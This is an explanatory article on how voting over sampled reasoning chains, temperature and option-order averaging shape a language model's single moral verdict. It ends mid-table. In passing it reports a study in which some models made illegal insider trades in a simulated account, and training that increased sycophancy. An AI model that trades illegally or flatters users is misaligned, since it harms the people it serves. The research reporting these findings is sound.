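# Combining repeated and reworded answers into one moral verdict from a language model

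## Why one model gives several answers to one moral question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people increasingly ask them about everyday moral problems, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva note in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). The same model can recommend one thing and then the opposite a minute later, or change its answer when someone swaps the order of the options or rewrites a sentence. Researchers and developers who need a single answer therefore collect several and merge them, and the result can depend on how they do it.

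A nurse finds that a colleague falsified one timesheet to care for a sick child, and must decide whether to report it. Someone describes the case to a model and offers two options, "report" and "do not report". Each answer's verdict is the option the model chooses. Let *p* be the share of answers with the verdict "report". If the model always gave the same verdict, *p* would be 0 or 1, but for a case like this one, with arguments on both sides, *p* may well lie in between.

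### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "The study found that". A model might put 8 percent on "participants", 6 percent on "women", 5 percent on "men", and smaller amounts on thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position, until the answer is complete.

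Most systems choose each token by sampling, which means they draw it at random according to the probabilities the model has assigned. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore produce different answers. The software could instead always take the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, but as Barolo explains, the text then tends to be repetitive.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. The model starts from a raw score $z_i$ for each candidate token $i$, and the temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

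$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one reduces them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four candidates that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the top candidate's probability is 0.637. It rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 also increases the lowest-scoring candidate's probability from 0.019 to 0.079.

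Suppose a model answered the nurse question with a single token, and "report" had a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. The same formula gives about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2, so the majority verdict stays the same but its margin changes.

That result no longer holds once the model reasons before it answers, as leading models now do. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers that thinking is always on for both models, and OpenAI offers no setting that turns reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. A chain is one sampled passage of step-by-step reasoning that ends in a verdict. The model generates it token by token, and each token affects those that follow, so a small early difference can grow. One chain on the nurse case may open with the hospital's need for honest records and end in "report". Another may open with the sick child,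 stress that it happened once, and end in "do not report". Ordinary random draws of single tokens, accumulated over a long text, are enough to make the chains diverge. Hydari and Iqbal caution against picturing a network that chooses at random among lines of argument.

When the model writes a chain of thought before its verdict, temperature can change the majority verdict as well as its margin. For example, suppose the opening about honest records has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to "report", while an opening about the child and an opening about loyalty have probabilities of 0.3 each and always lead to "do not report". Greedy decoding always takes the most likely opening, so *p*, the probability of "report", is 1. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a *p* of 0.4, which makes the repeatable greedy answer the minority answer.

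People who use these models often cannot remove the randomness from their answers. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Hydari and Iqbal trace much of this to the way companies run their servers. A server processes prompts from different users in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds off. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ. Real Python, a site for programmers, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so users of those models cannot set it to 0.

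### From text to verdict

A model returns text, which someone has to turn into a verdict. The easy way is to ask for a label, such as A or B, and look for it in the output. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) use a more general method. They group all the outputs that mean the same thing and add up their probabilities to get the probability of that answer. For example, "A", "I would report it" and "The nurse should tell the manager" would all count towards the probability of "report". They used this definition to survey 28 models on 680 ambiguous and 687 clear-cut moral scenarios.

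Nobody can list all those outputs, because their number grows exponentially with length, and many companies do not release the token probabilities anyway. So Scherrer and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling. They draw $M$ outputs $s_1,\dots,s_M$, apply a fixed rule $g$ that maps each output to an action, and count. For the nurse:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[g(s_i)=\text{report}]$$

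The term in the sum is 1 when the rule classifies an output as "report" and 0 otherwise, so $\hat p$ is the share defined above, measured over $M$ runs.

Some of the apparent variation in a model's verdicts can come from the rule $g$ that assigns a verdict to each reply, rather than from the model. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models give free-form advice on a personal conflict, they needed a second language model to sort the replies into five categories of blame, and two people who checked a sample of those replies agreed with each other only about two thirds of the time. A hedged reply to the nurse ("talk to your colleague first, and consider your duty to the hospital") might count as either verdict, or as neither.

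### Two sources of variation

The answers to the nurse question might vary for two reasons. The model generates answers partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different ones. The prompt may also differ in ways that are meant to leave the question the same. A question form is one particular wording, option order and labelling of a moral question. Scherrer and colleagues used six forms for every scenario, combining three templates with two option orders.

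The invented numbers in the table below show how the two sources might look together. Each row is one form of the question, run 100 times.

| Wording of the colleague's act | Option listed first | "Report" in 100 runs | *p* | Most frequent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "falsified a timesheet" | report | 80 | 0.80 | report |
| "falsified a timesheet" | do not report | 45 | 0.45 | do not report |
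| "claimed hours not worked" | report | 65 | 0.65 | report |
| "claimed hours not worked" | do not report | 30 | 0.30 | do not report |

Chance accounts for the 20 runs in the first row that went the other way. Only the order of the options changes between the first and second rows, and *p* drops by 35 percentage points. Chance can hardly explain a drop that large, since a share measured over 100 runs is typically off by only four or five points. With one run per form, nobody could tell the effect of order from chance, because a "report" from the first form and a "do not report" from the second could also occur if the order made no difference.

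Pooling the runs from all forms hides whether a model's answers vary within each form or between forms. Suppose one model has a *p* of 0.5 in every form, and another has a *p* of 1 in half of the forms and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.5. For the first model, the case seems evenly balanced. The second gives the same answer every time within a form, but which answer it gives depends on the form. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report both the average uncertainty within a form and the consistency between forms. They concede that a model with low uncertainty and low consistency is hard to interpret. Such a model appears to hold a definite view, but its answer can change when the question is reworded.

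Separating the sources of variation requires repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on Reddit where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. They gave each dilemma to four models three times, used the most common verdict as the baseline, and then tested edited versions. Some of the edits that changed verdicts seem minor. Adding a sentence about unusually warm weather for the season to a story about a relationship changed the verdicts of at least three of the four models. So did removing the narrator's height, age and weight from another story, though these details may have mattered because the dispute was about body image.

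However, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva picked those examples because so many models switched. Over the whole collection, small edits of this kind changed verdicts about as often as merely asking again did. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed verdicts roughly three times as often as the small edits, well beyond chance. But it is less clear that the question stayed the same in these retellings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such a rewrite can subtly alter how intentional an act seems or how close the people are to one another, so an edit meant to preserve the question may still change it.

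The invented table probably overstates how much rewording affects current models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent model families gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, though ten pairs is a small sample. Option order can still matter. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing it changed 14.3 percent of one model's verdicts on ambiguous scenarios before any extra training.

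### Three ways to merge the answers, and why anyone would

The self-consistency vote addresses random variation by sampling several chains of reasoning from one prompt and returning the most frequent verdict. Order averaging presents the options in different orders, matches each answer to the option it names (so that "A" in one order and "B" in the other can both count as "report"), and averages the results. Paraphrase averaging asks the question in several wordings that are meant to be equivalent and averages the answers. The aggregate is the single verdict or score that any of these methods produces.

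The three methods can disagree about the nurse. A vote on the first form in the table returns "report", and a vote on the second returns "do not report". More runs would only make each result more certain. Order averaging gives a *p* of 0.625 with the first wording, which means "report", and 0.475 with the second, which means "do not report". An equal average over all four forms gives 0.55, which narrowly favors "report".

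The most common reason for wanting one verdict is to advise somebody. The nurse has to do one thing or the other, and a chatbot that randomly gives different answers to two colleagues in the same position is a poor adviser. It might still be better to tell the nurse that the answers were split. Developers who use one model's verdicts as labels for training another model usually want one label per case, and labels that flip at random add noise to the training.

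Other researchers want to measure a model's values. Scherrer and colleagues say they want to find the choices a model makes regardless of a question's exact wording, which cannot be done with only one wording. For their purpose, the score may be more useful than the verdict, because scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both give the verdict "report" but describe very different models.

The most ambitious use treats each answer as a hasty attempt at the question. If the errors in the attempts are independent and have no common direction, combining many attempts might cancel the errors and leave something close to what someone would conclude after careful thought. The standard is idealized reflection, which means what a person or group would judge if they were better informed, free of error and given time to think. For the nurse, that might mean knowing the hospital's rules and how a report would affect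 the colleague, noticing any slip in the reasoning, and weighing the matter for as long as it takes. The standard makes sense even if nobody has actually reached that conclusion.

Any merged verdict raises two questions. The first is whether the verdict is well defined, or whether "the model's answer" to the nurse question depends on which forms of the question are used, how they are weighted and how the answers are combined. The second is whether even a fully specified aggregate can stand in for what idealized reflection would conclude.

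## Voting over sampled chains of reasoning

Self-consistency voting keeps the wording of a question fixed, so it addresses only the randomness in sampling. It was developed to improve answers to arithmetic and commonsense questions, which have one right answer. Researchers have since used it on moral questions, even though these may not have a single right answer.

### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, first show a model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its steps before it answers. They then sample several chains from the same prompt, at a temperature above zero so that the chains differ. A short program finds the final answer in each chain by looking for the words "The answer is". The reasoning plays no further part: they count the answers and return the most common one. If there are $m$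 chains and chain $i$ ends in the answer $a_i$, the result is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

The sum counts the chains that end in answer $a$, and "arg max" picks the answer with the highest count. If 16 of 25 chains about the nurse end in "report", the vote returns "report".

The gains were large for the models of the time. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5 percent right with greedy decoding and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 chains. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned it, adjusted for length. That gave 74.1 percent, almost the same as a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its chains, so the weights did not separate good solutions from bad ones well.

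Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the method works because a hard problem usually has several sound routes to the same right answer, while mistakes can happen at any step and lead to many different wrong numbers. The right answer may therefore be the most common one even if most chains go wrong.

Half of that explanation fails when a question has only two possible answers, such as "report" and "do not report", because all the wrong chains must then reach the same answer. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) imagine 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them correct, and a vote over nine drawn at random. The vote is right 97.8 percent of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all different, but 20.5 percent of the time if they are all the same.

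Real samples suggest that voting on mathematics problems often succeeds because the wrong answers are scattered. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition problems. The right answer was the most common one on 45 percent of the problems, but it made up more than half of the attempts on only 20 percent. More than half of the vote's successes therefore depended on the wrong answers disagreeing with each other. On a yes-or-no question, a right verdict that fewer than half of the chains reach will usually lose, and sampling more chains makes the loss more certain.

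### What more chains can settle

When the model, prompt and settings are fixed, the probability of each verdict is the total probability of the chains that end in it. A vote over sampled chains estimates which verdict is most probable. Bay and Yearick prove that the winner converges on the model's most probable answer as the number of chains grows, whether or not that answer is right.

For two options and an odd number of chains $n$, the chance that a majority returns "report" is

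$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $p$ is again the share of chains that end in "report". The table gives some values.

| Share of chains ending in "report" | 1 chain | 5 chains | 25 chains | 101 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Five chains are enough when the model strongly favors one verdict. When *p* is 0.6, it takes about 65 chains for the vote to return "report" 95 percent of the time, and when *p* is 0.52, it takes about 1,700. The number depends on the margin between the two most common verdicts, which is 0.2 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.04 when *p* is 0.52. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of chains needed grows with one over the square of that margin, so a margin one fifth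 as large needs roughly 25 times as many chains.

There is also a guarantee that covers any number of options. According to a proposition in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a vote over $K$ chains returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma$ is the margin. The guarantee is cautious. For 101 chains and a *p* of 0.6 it promises 87 percent, when the true figure is 98. It also requires the margin, which nobody knows beforehand and which has to be estimated from the chains themselves. That makes the cost hard to predict for the closest cases, which are also the most expensive ones.

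All these figures describe how reliably the vote returns the model's most likely verdict. If "report" is the wrong thing for the nurse to do and *p* is 0.6, a single chain gives bad advice 60 percent of the time, and a vote over 101 chains gives it 98 percent of the time.

The sample often contains the right answer even when the vote picks a wrong one. In Bay and Yearick's mathematics data, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88 percent of the problems, but the vote was correct on only 45 percent and stopped improving after about 64 attempts. A programmer with a test suite or a mathematician with a proof checker could search the sample for the correct attempt, but nobody has such a checker for the nurse's dilemma. The dilemma also has only two options, so almost any large sample will contain both verdicts, and the presence of the right one means little.

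### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added. The table above is an instance of the theorem if "report" is the correct verdict. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to several kinds of panel, including repeated samples from a single model, but covers only questions with a true answer.

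*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's premises: voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, and each chooses exactly one of two options. Most of these hold for chains drawn from one prompt. The chains are equally competent because they come from the same model with the same settings, and the prompt can require a choice between two options.

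Independence holds too, even though the chains all come from one model, because once the question is fixed, the outcome of one draw doesn't affect the next. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five separate sessions on the same 500 problems. After accounting for each problem's difficulty, they found a correlation of 0.0007 between attempts at the same problem.

The remaining premise is that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and it must hold for each question separately, not just on average. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them, each chain is right with probability 0.8. On the other 30, each chain is right with probability 0.2 because of some bias in how the model handles them. The average chain is right 62 percent of the time. Putting 0.62 into the theorem suggests that a vote over 101 chains would be right more than 99 percent of the time, but the vote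 gets almost exactly 70 of the 100 questions right, and adding more chains does not help.

In this example, two chains on the same question tend to be right together or wrong together. If the question is picked at random, the correlation between them is 0.32, even though the draws on each question are independent. Bay and Yearick found the same kind of correlation, about 0.40, in their mathematics data. A model's samples make correlated errors because the chains come from the same model and share its bias, not because one draw affects another. Detecting the correlation requires comparing results over many questions.

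Suppose that training has made a model give too much weight to workplace rules. It might then lean towards "report" in the nurse case, and towards following the rule in many similar cases. Voting would reduce the random variation between chains, but it wouldn't correct this bias because every chain would share it.

### How often shared error defeats a vote

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with 64 samples per question. Voting over 64 samples instead of using one lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for the first model and 65.7 percent for the second. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for the first model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the second, because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed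 the losses.

This result is partly arithmetic, because voting raises the chance of a correct answer where the most common answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong, and these models were usually wrong. Voting would lower accuracy on fewer questions for models that are better at science. Bahuguna's findings on agreement are more troubling, because agreement is all that a user without an answer key can see. Where the first model's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. Where the second model's samples agreed most, it was right 28.6 percent of the time, less often than where they agreed least. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

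Polling several different models, in the hope that their biases differ, barely improved on the best single model in one test. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 items about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. If the models had erred independently, the majority should have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors.

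Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes, with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the equivalent number of independent votes above about 2.6.

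Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but identifying which one required the answer key.

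### Competence without an answer key

All of these tests had an answer key, so the researchers could tell when a vote was wrong. The nurse's question has no agreed key, and it is unclear what it would mean for a chain to be "more likely right than wrong".

Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, and 84.5 percent of the time when they split eight to six. A close vote therefore lowers confidence in the majority, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

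That calculation assumes the advisers' competence is known to be 0.7. In the nurse's case, we know only that about 60 percent of the sampled chains answer "report". Each chain's competence is 0.6 if "report" is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. In the second case, the theorem implies that adding chains makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The vote count is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one holds.

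Researchers can define the right verdict as what people in some group would say, then build an answer key to which the jury theorem applies. Kohli's key was itself a majority vote among 100 human annotators for each item, so even there a "correct" answer meant agreement with most of the annotators. Such a key records the group's opinion. If nurses in two countries differ about loyalty to colleagues, the same chain could be competent by one country's key and incompetent by the other's.

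Defining the right verdict as the one the model gives most often would be no better. With two options and no tie, every chain would then be more likely right than wrong, whatever the model said, so the theorem would hold but give nobody a reason to follow the advice.

A third possibility is to measure competence against idealized reflection, meaning the verdict that a well-informed and careful person would reach. The theorem would then support the vote if a single chain is more likely than not to reach that verdict. Whether this condition holds depends on the model and the particular question, and counting more chains does not show that it holds.

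### Voting on a moral test

Moral Scenarios, part of a widely used set of exams for language models, bases its answer key on people's standards. Each item describes two actions, and the model judges whether each is clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020. In one item, the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack and then in the suburbs. The model chooses among the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong".

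Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, gave this test to Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, although they had expected it to help, as it does in mathematics. They also ran each version of the prompt with a self-consistency vote over five responses. In the table, "Thought experiments" refers to their method, in which the model writes questions about what would change if the details of the case were different, then answers them before giving a verdict.

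| Prompt | Single response | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.09% | 53.97% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.18% | 50.00% |
| Thought experiments | 66.15% | 66.26% |
| Direct answer, after five worked examples | 68.04% | 64.25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, after five worked examples | 75.31% | 78.55% |
| Thought experiments, after five worked examples | 72.74% | 80.45% |

Without worked examples, voting made both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning about 3 points worse. With worked examples, the same voting rule improved step-by-step reasoning by about 3 points and thought experiments by nearly 8. This fits the view that voting amplifies whichever answer the prompt already makes most likely. The examples, which included reasoning the researchers wrote by hand, presumably made the right answer the most likely one on more questions.

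The experiment is old and covers one model and one task, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models. Ma and colleagues also point out that some items leave out facts that would matter. In one, the model has to judge whether it was wrong to have cut many children's hair last week, without being told why it was done or whether anyone had agreed to it. On an item like that, the answer key may be no better than the model's answer.

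### Temperature and reasoning budget

So far the model's most frequent verdict has been treated as a single thing, but it depends on the settings. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) makes this explicit in its notation. The probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P_{\theta,\tau}(a\mid x)=\sum_{y:\,A(y)=a}\pi_{\theta,\tau}(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is a chain, $A(y)$ is the answer it ends in, and $\pi$ is the probability of producing that chain. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model and $\tau$ for the temperature. A different temperature changes the probability of every chain, and with it the sum for each answer. The most frequent answer therefore belongs to a model at a certain temperature.

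The earlier example with three openings shows how the winner can change. At temperature 1, the opening that leads to "report" had a probability of 0.4, and the two that lead to "do not report" had 0.3 each. If each opening is a single token, the share of "report" at temperature $T$ is

$$p(T)=\frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T}+2\times 0.3^{1/T}}$$

The probability that a chain ends in "report" is 0.57 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.43 at 0.7. The majority changes from "report" to "do not report" at a temperature of about 0.42. Two researchers who each ran thousands of chains, one at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, would get stable but opposite verdicts. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for some models and 0.7 for others. They found that gains in accuracy were robust to such choices, but robust average accuracy in arithmetic does not show that the majority verdict on a contested moral case stays the same.

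Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how temperature affects models' choices in a moral dilemma. They put seven models in charge of a simulated trading account, with the option to trade illegally on inside information, and ran each model 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3 percent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 percent at 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. A majority vote over its runs would have gone overwhelmingly against the trade at temperature 0 but narrowly in favor at 0.6.

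That narrow majority is uncertain. When Libert and colleagues repeated batches of 300 runs at the same temperature, the rate varied by 3 to 10 points, so DeepSeek's true rate at 0.6 could be just under one half. But the change from near-unanimity to an even split is much too large to be noise. The effect is not universal. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade at any temperature, and Mistral Small made it in most runs at every temperature. Libert and colleagues suspect that the three models that always refused may have learned to recognize this published scenario.

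Chance plays the smallest role at temperature 0, but DeepSeek was still not fully repeatable there, making the trade in about one run in 20. Greedy decoding, which temperature 0 approximates, can also return the minority verdict, as in the example with three openings. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but that does not make it more correct than other settings, since a company's training produced those probabilities and could have produced others. Anthropic fixes the temperature at 1 for recent Claude models, so users know which distribution they are sampling from but cannot choose it.

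The reasoning budget, which limits how long a model may think before it answers, also changes the distribution of its answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five models judged 100 moral scenarios with thinking off or at its minimum, and then with it on. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode. The majority verdicts in the two modes differed on 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5.

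Those numbers are small, and some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model's three answers within one mode differed from each other on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Verdicts were also stable enough that a single answer would have matched the vote on most of these scenarios. The amount of "thinking" varied widely between models, with Claude using an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen using 2,639. A vote over "reasoned" answers could therefore draw on very short or very long reasoning, depending on the model.

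Thinking seemed to bring the models somewhat closer to agreement on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. The average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but this increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. On four scenarios where all five models had agreed, thinking made one of them dissent. Thinking also changed the moral theory a model gave as the basis for its verdict more often than it changed the verdict, which would matter for a vote on reasons instead of verdicts.

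Reasoning can also move verdicts in a consistent direction. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that, in dilemmas where a model must save either a group or an individual, models that reasoned before deciding saved the group more often than models that decided first and explained afterwards. Yet the reasons they gave appealed more often to duties and rights, and less often to outcomes. Readers might see the shift in verdicts as an improvement or a distortion, depending on whether they believe numbers should count in such cases. Whoever sets the reasoning budget therefore influences the verdict, and a larger sample only measures the result of that choice more precisely.

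### Repeatability

Voting reduces the role of chance in the verdict, so two nurses who ask the same question are more likely to get the same advice. This is a good defense of voting even if the advice is wrong. When *p* is 0.6, their verdicts match only 52 percent of the time with one chain each, 74 percent with a vote over 25 chains each, and 96 percent with a vote over 101.

A company could give consistent answers with less computation by storing the first answer to each question and giving it to everyone who asks again. But with a *p* of 0.6, the stored answer would be the model's minority verdict 40 percent of the time, and another company using the same model could easily store the opposite one. Outsiders with the same model, prompt and settings can measure what a vote estimates, which makes a vote more useful to researchers checking each other's work and to anyone who wants to hold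 a company to account for its model's advice.

Voting helps least in the closest cases. If *p* is 0.52 and two nurses each get the majority verdict from a separate set of 101 chains, their verdicts match only about 55 percent of the time.

Repeatable verdicts can also make a model's judgment look better than it is. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping it would also judge them well. After training, its verdicts changed less often when the options were swapped. Two variants of the training produced the same gain in stability but more sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). The researchers concluded that training can improve this kind of consistency without improving the judgment it is supposed to indicate. Voting over many chains makes verdicts more stable without any training, so the resulting stability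 is even weaker evidence of good judgment.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless using labels from another model instead of from people. Anthropic first tested whether models could pick the better of two responses, on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Reasoning step by step helped the larger models, and averaging the answer probabilities from five sampled chains gave a further small improvement.

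Bai and colleagues used only one chain of reasoning for each harmlessness label in their training data. Once a chain has stated which response is better, the model gives that response a probability close to 1, even if another chain would have favored the other response. They note that getting a graded probability would have required several chains per label. Instead, they forced every probability into the range from 40 to 60 percent, which kept the direction of the chain's verdict but discarded most of its confidence. Without that limit, the trained chatbot gave more extreme responses.

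For each comparison, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" drew one of 16 differently worded principles at random, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. It found that this mixture gave more robust results than a single principle. Sampling more chains from one principle would only have shown more precisely which response that wording favors, and the paper did not compare this approach with the mixture.

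## Averaging over the order of the options

Sampling more chains from one prompt cannot show how the model would have answered with the options in the other order. Reordering the options is probably less likely to alter a question's meaning than any other change, so averaging over orders is the cleanest test of whether merging answers can produce a single well-defined verdict.

### The procedure

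For a question with $k$ options, order averaging gives each option the average of its probabilities over the different orders. If $G$ is the set of orders, $|G|$ is their number, and $P_g(a)$ is the probability that the model picks option $a$ in order $g$, the score of $a$ is

$$\bar P(a)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}P_g(a)$$

Each answer has to be matched to the option it names before the answers are counted, because a letter stands for different options in different orders. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 500 four-option science questions, each with its options in 16 different orders. The majority answer was right on 94.6 percent of questions when they matched each letter to its option. When they counted letters alone, it was right on 24.4 percent, no better than guessing.

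### Why equal weights are natural

Suppose a model picks "report" with probability 0.9 when it is listed first and 0.3 when it is listed second. A researcher who originally wrote the question with "report" first, and gives that order 70 percent of the weight, gets an average of 0.72. A colleague who originally wrote the options in the reverse order and used the same rule would get 0.48, and so the opposite verdict. With equal weights, both get 0.6.

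The same holds for any number of options, because the reorderings form a finite group: doing one reordering after another gives a reordering, and every reordering can be undone by another. Applying every reordering to any starting list therefore produces the same set of lists. Tahmasebi and Weber use this fact to prove that the equal-weight average does not depend on the starting order. No other weights have this property for every model, since any extra weight on one reordering would fall on a different list when the starting list changed. Different wordings of a question do not form a group, so they have no such natural weights.

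This symmetry argument doesn't show whether averaging makes answers more accurate. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) prove a result about accuracy that holds for any weights. They score a prediction by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so lower is better. If "report" is right in the example above, the two orders score 0.11 and 1.20, an average of 0.65, while the averaged prediction of 0.6 scores 0.51. If "do not report" is right, the two orders average 1.33 and the averaged prediction scores 0.92. In both cases, averaging scores better than picking an order at random does on average. The order that favors the right answer scores better still, but nobody can tell which order that is without already knowing the answer.

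The proof requires that reordering the options leaves the right answer unchanged, and Chlon and colleagues warn against averaging over orders that alter the task. If the nurse's options were "report it", "speak to the colleague first" and "neither of the above", the third would make sense only when listed last.

### All the orders or only the rotations

Two options have two orders, four have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million. A common way to limit the number is to use only the $k$ cyclic orders of $k$ options, produced by repeatedly moving the first option to the end of the list. For four options these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option then appears in each position exactly once.

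The cyclic orders do not balance which option comes directly before which. B comes directly after A in three of the four, and A never comes directly after B. Across all 24 orders, each happens six times. If a model's rating of an option depends partly on contrast with the one before it, so that "tell the manager" is rated as harsher after "say nothing" than after "call the police", rotating the list will not cancel the effect.

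Averaging over rotations also makes the result depend on the starting order. The 24 orders of four options fall into six sets of four, and rotating ABCD gives a different set from rotating DCBA. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared these two sets on 1,200 factual and commonsense questions, using two very small Qwen models. With one order from each set, the models' answers differed on 42 and 28 percent of questions. After averaging over all four orders in each set, they still differed on 19 and 15 percent. Larger models' answers would presumably differ less between the sets. Averaging over all 24 orders removes the dependence on starting order. The problem doesn't arise with two options, because the two rotations are the only possible orders.

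### Separating the stance from the pull of position

With two orders, some simple algebra separates the model's leaning towards an option from its leaning towards a place in the list. Let $r_1$ be the probability of "report" when it comes first, and $r_2$ the probability when it comes second. Treat each as one half, plus a part that belongs to the option, plus or minus a part that belongs to the place:

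$$r_1=\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{2}+\tfrac{b}{2},\qquad r_2=\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{2}-\tfrac{b}{2}$$

Adding the equations gives the stance, $s=r_1+r_2-1$, and subtracting them gives the pull of position, $b=r_1-r_2$. A stance of 1 means the model always answers "report", and −1 means it never does. A pull of 1 means it always takes the first option, and −1 means it always takes the second. In the example, the stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and the pull is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so position has three times as much influence as the content of the options.

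The average of the two probabilities is $(1+s)/2$. It depends only on the stance, so it doesn't show how strong the pull was. The table compares four imaginary models.

| Model | "Report" first | "Report" second | Average | Stance | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
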